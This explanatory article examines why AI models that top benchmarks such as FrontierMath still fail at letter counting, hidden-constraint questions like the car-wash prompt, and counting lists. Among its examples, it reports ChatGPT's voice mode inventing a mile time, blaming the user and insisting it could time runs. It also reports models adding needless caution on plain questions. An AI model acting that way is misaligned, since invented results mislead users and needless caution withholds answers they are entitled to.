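# Why AI systems that excel on benchmarks still fail at basic tasks

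## Uneven ability and how it is measured

AI systems in 2026 solve research-level mathematics problems but still get some questions wrong that most adults find easy. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the same model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In July 2026, a TikTok user asked GPT-Live-1, then the newest voice model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*).

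Uneven ability, or jagged intelligence, is a profile of strengths and weaknesses in which success on hard tasks does not predict success on tasks people find easy. A teacher who has watched a pupil solve differential equations can nearly always assume that the pupil can add fractions, but this kind of assumption is unreliable for an AI system with uneven ability.

The contrast between "seventeen" and FrontierMath involves two different models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Live-1, so it does not show that either one has uneven abilities.

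### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next token of text, often a word or part of a word, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, the network receives a passage with the end missing and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the network to make the actual continuation more probable. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Santa Fe Institute scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "expected" and a tiny one to "grapes".

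Many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate steps before answering. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. People often credit or blame the model for results the harness caused.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GSM8K, for instance, consists of over eight thousand school word problems. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell systems apart. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after Astra's result. A score reveals little about how a system compares with people unless there is also a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group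 makes a large difference, as the attempt to measure unevenness shows.

### From a frontier to an index

The image of a jagged edge comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which described a frontier with some tasks within AI's reach and others, apparently no harder, outside it. In a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 helped consultants complete 12.2% more tasks inside the frontier, work 25% faster and produce work of 40% higher quality. Outside the frontier, using GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points.

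The model was GPT-4 on both sides of the frontier, so the difference cannot come from comparing two products. But the trial measured people working with a model, so some of the 19 points may reflect consultants trusting a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided, rather than the model's own weakness.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied the idea to the model alone. *Jagged Intelligence* (Karpathy, 2024), a social media post of 25 July, listed basic errors by leading models: wrongly answering whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, making senseless moves at tic-tac-toe and, in GPT-4o's case, counting two r's in "barrier". According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, who had co-written the study of consultants, replied within three minutes with a link to the study, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might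 have come across the phrase before. Karpathy also drew a contrast with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, he said, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood (quoted in The Indian Express, April 2026).

In The Yale Review, Mitchell treats AI models' bizarre errors as evidence that whatever internal picture of the world the models have is unlike the human one. She also cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

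None of this yields a measurement. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed one. For each task $i$, take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The result says how many standard deviations above or below people the model stands. Morris and colleagues clip it at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is then the standard deviation of the clipped values across all $N$ tasks, with $\bar z$ as their mean:

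$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

An index of 0 means that the model is above or below people by the same amount on everything, so a system that is equally terrible at everything also scores 0. The worked example uses ARC-AGI-1 and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question school contest.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | z, mathematics | z, puzzles | J |
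|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro performed on par with roughly the top 3% of the human group in mathematics but the bottom 16% in visual puzzles. Its successor's abilities were more even, mostly because it did better on the puzzles.

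Morris and colleagues present these figures only to illustrate the method, and the caution is justified. Their mathematics baseline is an expert group, students who sit a selective contest, but their puzzle baseline is not an expert group. Measured against ordinary adults, the mathematics value would be much higher, and so would $J$. Saturation also distorts the index. A system with perfect scores on both tests, 15 out of 15 and 100%, would have z-values of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of about 0.47, whatever gaps it had elsewhere. $J$ also measures spread, which is not quite the same as unpredictability. A system that excelled at everything in textbooks and failed at everything else would have a high index, but anyone who knew that rule could predict its failures.

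Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". The baseline is human ability, which is itself uneven, so a model counts as smooth to the extent that it shares people's strengths and weaknesses. By this standard a pocket calculator is very jagged, because it adds faster than any accountant but can do nothing else an accountant does. People are the right comparison for judging which human work a system could take over, but they are a poor guide to what is hard for a machine.

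### What makes a task basic

"Basic" can mean that people find a task easy, that it takes few steps, or that it needs little specialist knowledge. Tasks are often basic in all three senses, but some are basic in only one or two.

The gamelike puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, are easy in the sense that average, untrained people can solve them. They are not short, because players get no instructions and have to discover the rules by trial and error. Recalling that hafnium's atomic number is 72 takes one step, but most people cannot do it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper requires only primary-school arithmetic, but it involves a hundred small multiplications and a lot of carrying, and many adults would make a mistake.

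The definition of uneven ability requires only that a task be "easy for people", without specifying why they find it easy. A short question, such as whether to walk or drive when a car needs to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, can draw on knowledge so ordinary that hardly anyone writes it down. Reading a clock face feels effortless to adults who have forgotten learning it. A model that fails at both may do so for different reasons.

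### Which system a result describes

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Karpathy argued in April 2026 that people who disagree about AI are often describing their experiences with different systems. Some had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. Others paid for models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking or Claude Opus 4.6 and ran them in programming harnesses such as Codex or Claude Code, where a model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base.

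ChatGPT's voice mode that spring ran on a model of the GPT-4o era whose knowledge ended in 2024, according to Willison (2026), a blogger who had early access to its replacement. Anyone who judged AI by that voice mode was judging a model about two years behind the best, a larger gap than most users would guess.

ChatGPT's voice mode failed at a basic timing task in a well-known video. The TikTok user Husk told it he was going to run a mile and asked it to time him. About five seconds later he said he was back, and it gave him a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds (Business Report, *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation*, 2026). When he objected, it said the mistake was his (Landymore, *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, watched the clip in an interview and called it "a known issue". He said the voice model had no way to start a timer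 and that it might take another year before that worked well (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start*).

Business Report concluded that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to lie about this, but the model's ordinary training could also explain the episode. A model trained to continue a conversation plausibly will give a running time when the conversation calls for one, and ten minutes is a plausible time for a mile.

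The harness lacked a timer, which is not evidence of how intelligent the model is. But the model was at fault for inventing a time, because it needed no tool to say that it could not time a run. When Husk later played it Altman's explanation, the assistant still insisted that it could, and it reported a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds for another mile that had ended almost instantly.

OpenAI replaced that model in July 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a successor that can listen while it speaks and that passes questions needing search or deeper reasoning to a stronger model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. OpenAI also claims "a better sense of time" for the successor, but the passage is about the give and take of conversation and does not establish that the model can time a run. The timer failure therefore applies to the model in use in spring 2026 and may not apply to its successor.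 The miscount of "seventeen" came from the new model, within about a day of its release. The question may have seemed too simple to pass to the stronger model.

By late October, at least five models answered under the name ChatGPT, so a screenshot captioned "I asked ChatGPT" could come from any of them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, typed questions went to GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans and to GPT-6 Sol on more expensive plans, while GPT-6 Astra answered only under the Pro reasoning option. Spoken questions went to GPT-Live-1.1 or, on Free and Go, to a smaller version called Quip. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* adds that the older voice modes remained available until 11 December 2026.

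Knowing exactly which model was tested is not always enough to interpret a score, because the score can also depend on the harness, the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the same day with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which favours no provider, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. (As recently as April, The Indian Express reported that leading systems had mastered none of these puzzles.) Morris and colleagues distinguish the bare model from the system around it for this sort of reason. Their index compares a bare model with unaided people, though in practice both will have tools.

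### How the choice of tasks skews the picture

Husk's videos show ChatGPT failing. Prompts that it answers correctly make dull videos, so he has good reason to leave them out. If a system gets 1% of everyday questions wrong, and someone tries 500 of them and posts only the five failures, viewers will see it fail every time.

The five failures would still be real. Even one, if other people can reproduce it, is enough to refute the claim that the system can do whatever an ordinary adult can, but it can't show how often the system fails. Famous failures also become less useful as tests over time. Most models can now count the r's in "strawberry", though GPT-Live-1 got it wrong, and Gizmodo pointed out that it is hard to tell whether models that get it right can count letters or whether developers trained them on that embarrassing question.

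Benchmark builders favour tasks with complete instructions and a definite answer because someone has to score the results, usually thousands of answers at a time. Mitchell quotes the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the contextual work of a profession, and that the field consistently overestimates the practical effect of AI as a result. Companies then select from the benchmark results, usually featuring in launch announcements the tests on which their new system beats its rivals. Developers can also train a model most easily on tasks that a program can check, so models tend to become strongest at the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure.

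A benchmark with fixed wording also tests only one way of phrasing each problem. In a problem that Mitchell reproduces in The Yale Review, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small, which doesn't change the answer of 190. Every model they tested did substantially worse on variations like this than on the originals. These results date from 2025 or earlier and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but they show that a high score on one set of problems may not carry over to slightly reworded versions.

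A fairer estimate would require fixing the list of tasks before seeing any results, but each source for such a list has drawbacks. Morris and colleagues consider the ten to twenty categories that psychologists use for human cognition, which are manageable but may miss skills that people don't have. Catalogues of working skills are closer to what users care about, but one European catalogue has about 14,000 entries, and choosing a subset brings back the selection problem. Records of what people actually ask models to do avoid that problem, but they lag behind current use, and presumably people stop asking for things that went badly. Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with the one its users experience. A wide gap could mean that users don't know how to get the best out of the model, or that the benchmark's tasks are not much like theirs.

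## Questions with an unstated condition

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) lists the assistants as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. An unstated condition like this, which decides the right answer, is called a hidden constraint.

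A few days later, the company Opper AI put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Some of the other 48 may have been right at least once, since a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

### Why a right answer can mislead

Li and colleagues argue that counting correct answers to such questions is a misleading way to measure this problem. A model may answer "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must come along, or because it tends to answer "drive" whenever it is given the choice. To tell these apart, a tester has to remove the constraint. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk, but a model with a general tendency to choose driving will still answer "drive".

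They began with seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network so that anyone can run it and read off exact probabilities. For each model they computed a score,

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the constraint as decisive, its car-wash scores would form a flat line below zero, because the car has to get there however short or long the trip is.

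In all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance much as the coffee score did, but from a lower starting point. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, and even 4.9 means odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour of walking. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need to bring the car had some effect, but at short range the distance had a larger one. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question.

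GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, preferred driving in all six, but its car-wash curve also sloped. It was nearly indifferent between walking and driving even for a coffee 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so a small shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. Anyone who had asked it only the original question would have concluded that it understood the problem.

Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, but for Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 at 10 metres and averages 4.9 over the whole range. They also report that the two curves correlate at 0.80 or more in every case, but any two curves that fall with distance will correlate, even if one falls much less steeply. The slope of the car-wash curve is better evidence. The researchers also inserted the word "Final:" directly after the question and read off the probabilities of the two answers, so the models had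 no chance to reason before answering. A model in reasoning mode might do better.

### Which conditions models miss

To find out how common the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday prompts, and gave each prompt ten times to 14 models. They describe no use of tools. The 142 basic questions each set a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against one of five kinds of hidden constraint:

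| Kind of constraint | Example | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1% of these questions right, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one, which is consistent with the distance experiment. Training text that links short distances with walking is a plausible cause, but it can't be confirmed from the benchmark, which records only answers.

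HOB also contains rewritten questions without the constraint, and the models averaged only 73.9% on them. This looks like the habit of favouring the cautious answer, but the evidence is poor. The rewrites differ from the originals by about ten words on average, so something other than the constraint may have changed the answer. The grader, another language model, was also given the constraint each question was about. When Li and colleagues later gave a GPT-5.4 grader the same kind of information, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to constraint-free questions as wrong.

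### Paired questions and selectivity

CORE-100, their second benchmark, fixes both problems. It has 100 scenarios, each with an "active" version that includes the constraint and a "removed" version that doesn't. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. In one pair, the active version is about a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the removed version is about a lamp, which isn't. The model picks one of two labelled options, so no grader has to interpret its answer. Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026, with default reasoning settings and an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's question).

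Let $p_A$ be the share of active questions on which a model chooses the cautious action, meaning the one that would satisfy the constraint, and $p_R$ the share of removed questions on which it chooses the same action although nothing requires it. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always answers "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so it scores 0 even though it gets every trick question right. A model that picks its answers by coin toss also scores 0.

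Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action on every active question and on 18% of the removed questions, so its selectivity is $1.00 - 0.18 = 0.82$. It would have come first of the ten models on an ordinary benchmark of trick questions, but it came fourth when the questions were paired.

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ | $p_A$, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
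| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. That is exactly the condition under which ordinary accuracy flatters a model. If the paired score is the average of accuracy on the two versions, $\frac{1}{2}(p_A + 1 - p_R)$, then ordinary accuracy exceeds it by half the gap between the two error rates:

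$$p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A + 1 - p_R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_R - (1 - p_A)\big)$$

For Claude Opus 4.6 this comes to 9 percentage points and for GPT-5.4 to 11.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and only slightly. Its 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.92 includes the raters' score of 0.867, so it is better described as level with them than as better. The human score is also uncertain, since the raters scored 0.80 on the first 54 scenarios added to the benchmark and 0.95 on the next 28.

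Li and colleagues report mixed results, though they conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. GPT-5.4 answered only 47% of presence questions correctly, and the average model chose driving just 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every presence question correctly, and by July they mostly made the opposite error. The viral question may have helped, since developers had five months to train on it and others like it. The choice between two labelled options may also have made the unstated condition easier to spot, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 80.6% on HOB's presence questions, which it answered in free text.

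### Whether the questions are fair

A common reply is that these questions are ambiguous. Perhaps the car is already at the car wash, or its owner wants to look at the queue first. Asking whether to walk or drive also implies that both would work, and a cooperative listener might reasonably accept that.

The human ratings partly test this. Five people judged each version of each scenario and could answer "both", "depends" or "neither" instead of choosing an action. In CORE-100, 96.5% of ratings favoured the cautious action on the active versions, compared with 9.8% on the removed versions. People who read the same words as the models evidently didn't find them ambiguous.

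However, the same ratings decided which scenarios entered the benchmark. At least four of a scenario's five raters had to agree, so high agreement was guaranteed. Of 141 candidates, 41 were excluded. Some had constraints that aren't common knowledge or aren't always true. For example, raters would walk to the post office about a passport regardless of its appointment rules, and many jewellers do replace watch batteries. HOB had no such screening, so some of the mistakes it records may be defensible answers.

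Li and colleagues list the car-wash question, scenario A1-001 in HOB, among 15 that failed validation even after a rewrite. They don't record which requirement it failed. It may have been agreement about the answer, but it may equally have been how natural the wording sounded, or the removed version. So the objection could have some force against the most famous question of this type, though it has little against the 100 that passed validation.

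The complaint that these are trick questions, which needn't matter much in ordinary use, is easier to answer because the removed versions contain no trick. They are plain questions, such as whether to carry a lamp a short distance, and the ten models chose the unnecessarily cautious action on them between 12% and 39% of the time.

### Distracting details

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call this failure salience bias. Prominent but irrelevant details, usually numbers, lead a model to calculate while overlooking what the task requires. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 impossible requests presented as planning problems, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.

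The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. These results don't show how often models fail on everyday requests, because Wu and colleagues tried candidate questions on a strong model, kept those it failed and rewrote those it got right. Their scoring is also strict. A model fails if it points out the impossibility but does the calculation anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44.0% of the questions. It is debatable whether this shows a lack of common sense or too much willingness to comply, but it differs from failing to notice the impossibility.

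When Wu and colleagues asked about such cases again without the planning problem, the models could often supply the relevant common sense. The researchers infer that the models have the knowledge but don't apply it while working on a task. This is plausible, although removing the planning problem also makes the unstated condition much easier to notice. CORE-100 provides similar evidence. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the prerequisite, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on active questions rose from 80% to 97%.

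In the best-known tests of distraction, from 2024, Apple's researchers added irrelevant remarks, like the one about small kiwis, to arithmetic problems that already stated everything needed. The distance in the car-wash question is also a distraction, but there the model must also supply a fact that nobody has mentioned. Irrelevant remarks alone seem to do little harm to newer models in simple choices. When Li and colleagues added one to each CORE-100 question as a control (the couch has a light grey cover), no model's accuracy fell by more than 2.3 percentage points. The control did not repeat the arithmetic tests, but it is a good reason to treat their results as a record of older models. On SaliTrap's harder questions, which contain several distracting numbers, the models did worse with each number added.

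### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If the models already have the knowledge, a better prompt might bring it out. Jo, an independent researcher who runs an interview-coaching system, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the car-wash question 20 times with each of six prompts. With no system prompt, the model never recommended driving. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Giving it facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, produced 6 correct answers out of 20. A prompt based on STAR, a formula from interview preparation, made the model set out the situation, task, action and result in order. This produced 17 correct answers, and adding the user's details and some background raised the number to 20.

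The "task" step appears to be responsible for the successes. In all 17 of them, the model had written that the task was to get the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described the task as getting the person there. A model generates each token from the text so far, so once it has written the constraint down, the rest of its answer is based partly on that constraint.

The success didn't carry over to a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning mode off. With the ten-line STAR prompt, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With the same STAR instructions inside the coaching system's prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 for one user profile and 6 out of 20 for another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model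 to answer before it has reasoned. In one informal test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

That explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate in an interview and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, and either could have lowered the score. Jo also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the perfect score may be partly due to the newer model.

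Both studies test only the version of the question in which driving is right, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving to everyone would also score 100%. The prompt probably did more than that, because in each of the 100 successes the model mentioned that the car had to be at the destination. But a model can also bring up a constraint where it doesn't apply, and a single question can't show whether this model would.

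Li and colleagues ran this check on four models with other prompts. When they asked GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, the share of HOB prompts it got right ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, but its selectivity on CORE-100 fell by 0.04 because it applied absent constraints more often. Of the twelve such comparisons they planned in advance, three prompts on each of four models, only one showed a gain that remained significant after statistical correction. DeepSeek R1 gained 0.04 when asked to break the goal into steps, the prompt closest to STAR's task step.

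A fourth prompt told the models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on active questions barely changed, so the prompt would have seemed harmless in a test that used only those questions. On the removed questions, its rate of unnecessary caution rose by 31 percentage points, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

None of this refutes STAR, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Claude Opus 4.6 also had no room to improve on the active questions, and GPT-5.4 improved on HOB's questions without a constraint too, so greater caution can't explain all of its gain. But the usual demonstration tests only one version of the car-wash question, and showing that the problem is fixed requires results from both.

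### SimpleBench and the newest models

The longest record of progress on questions like these comes from SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations that includes deliberate tricks. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, there are 213 questions with six options each, and the score is the average over five runs. The standard prompt includes the instruction to "always pick the most realistic answer", which is something of a hint.

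The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. By November 2025, GPT-5 had reached 56.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 76.4%, though GPT-5.1 scored only 53.2%. Doroshenko recorded in a newsletter that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 79.6%.

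Models may have passed that baseline since, but this is uncertain. In mid-November 2026, the introduction on SimpleBench's website still listed Claude Fable as the top model. However, *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, reports a leaderboard from 8 September with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified, but they may well be right, because the website's introduction has lagged behind its leaderboard before. In November 2025, the introduction still gave the number of tested models as 13, while the table below it had 51.

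The human baseline comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, so the exact order of the scores matters less than it seems. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, which makes 81.9%, 83.6% and 86.6% all compatible with ordinary human performance. By this measure, the gap that SimpleBench was designed to show has closed or nearly closed in about two years.

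SimpleBench scores each question on its own, so a model can gain from a general tendency to reject obvious answers. CORE-100 is the better test of that tendency, but its newest answers date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Even if those two models' high SimpleBench scores are correct, they don't show how often the models wrongly treat a question as having a catch.

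## Counting and keeping track

Everything needed to count the r's in "strawberry" is in the question, but leading models used to answer two. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces an August 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT still answered two after a user spelled out the word and pointed to each r.

### How text becomes tokens

The usual explanation starts with how a language model receives text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as learning chunks of words from how often they occur. The method starts with single characters, merges the most common neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one or two tokens and rare words as several. The number also depends on the tokenizer. *How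 Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another.

The tokenizer then replaces each token with an ID number, and the network looks up a long list of values for that ID. If the tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", the network receives three of these lists and no letters. The ID for "berry" doesn't indicate that it contains two r's. A model can still learn spelling from training text in which people spell words out, but it has to learn each token's spelling separately. Small models do this badly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) because models of around 3 billion couldn't spell single tokens accurately enough to study.

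Spelling a word out helps because each letter then normally becomes its own token. Once a model has written "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", it generates its answer from text that contains three separate r's. Users recommended this remedy in a 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, but it doesn't always work. In Opper's *How many R's are in strawberry?*, a multiple-choice poll of six models, GPT-5.2 spelled the word correctly and wrote that it had three r's, but chose two as its answer.

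### Whether current models still miscount letters

Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all counted three r's in "strawberry" and listed the letters or their positions, in answers Opper had published by July 2026. Models have more trouble with other words. When ChatGPT's official account announced on 28 April 2026 that it could finally count the r's in "strawberry", users tried "cranberry" instead. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 found two r's in that word instead of three. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overview kept finding p's in "Google". In July, GPT-Live-1 miscounted letters in "seventeen".

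*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 fail on slight variations of the "strawberry" question, such as ones with misspelled or invented words, although the leading models of the time could answer the original. This fits the suspicion that developers trained their models on "strawberry" itself. The screenshots come from deliberate attempts to trip up the models, so they don't show how often ordinary users would see such mistakes. All these failures also predate GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, which now answer most typed questions in ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether those models make the same mistakes.

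### Counting identical items

Yank-Jacobs doubts that tokenization is to blame, since "strawberry" is a common word and its tokens must be familiar to any model. But "berry" can appear very often in a model's training data without being spelled out, so this argument isn't decisive. Lists of single-token items are a better test, because counting them doesn't require knowing which letters a token contains. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small open models the word "apple" ten times in a row, which came to exactly ten tokens. Llama-3.2-3B counted 14 apples, and two other models counted 8. With commas between the words, two of these three models answered correctly.

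In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) of Stanford ran a similar test on 205 models, including most of the leading ones up to August 2026. They gave each model a string of a's separated by commas and asked for the number of a's as a single integer. They started with one a and added one at a time, up to a maximum of 3,000, testing each length once. The models had no tools, and only the exact number counted as correct.

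Counting capacity is the longest list of identical items that a model counts exactly more often than not. It isn't the same as the point of the first mistake, which was usually an isolated slip. To find it, Dai and Fan tried every place at which the record of $n$ answers could be cut in two. If the first $k$ answers include $c_1$ correct ones and the rest include $c_2$, the accuracies on the two sides are $\hat p_1 = c_1/k$ and $\hat p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$. The best cut is the one that makes the whole record most probable, which means maximising

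$$L(k) = \hat p_1^{\,c_1}\,(1-\hat p_1)^{k-c_1}\;\hat p_2^{\,c_2}\,(1-\hat p_2)^{n-k-c_2}$$

subject to $\hat p_1 > \tfrac12 > \hat p_2$. Suppose that a model counts every list up to 50 correctly except one of 17 items, and then gets only one of the next ten right. The best cut is after 50, with accuracies of 98% and 10%, so its capacity is 50 and not 16.

Every model whose boundary Dai and Fan could determine lost count long before 3,000. The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, and many newer models had much lower capacities:

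| | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Dai and Fan report that median capacity rose 1.6-fold between the 2023 and 2026 models, while the median context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew about 80-fold. But the 2023 group has only four models, and its median capacity of 35 is higher than the 27 for 2024. Measured from 2024, the difference in growth is smaller but still large, with capacity doubling and context windows growing about eightfold.

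The study didn't include human participants. The paper's claim that a person with a pencil has no limit is fair, since the person can cross off each item. But anyone counting 300 identical letters on a screen by eye could easily lose their place, so the highest capacities aren't evidence of failure at a task people find easy. A capacity of 50 is harder to excuse, especially in a model that can write thousands of tokens of working before it answers.

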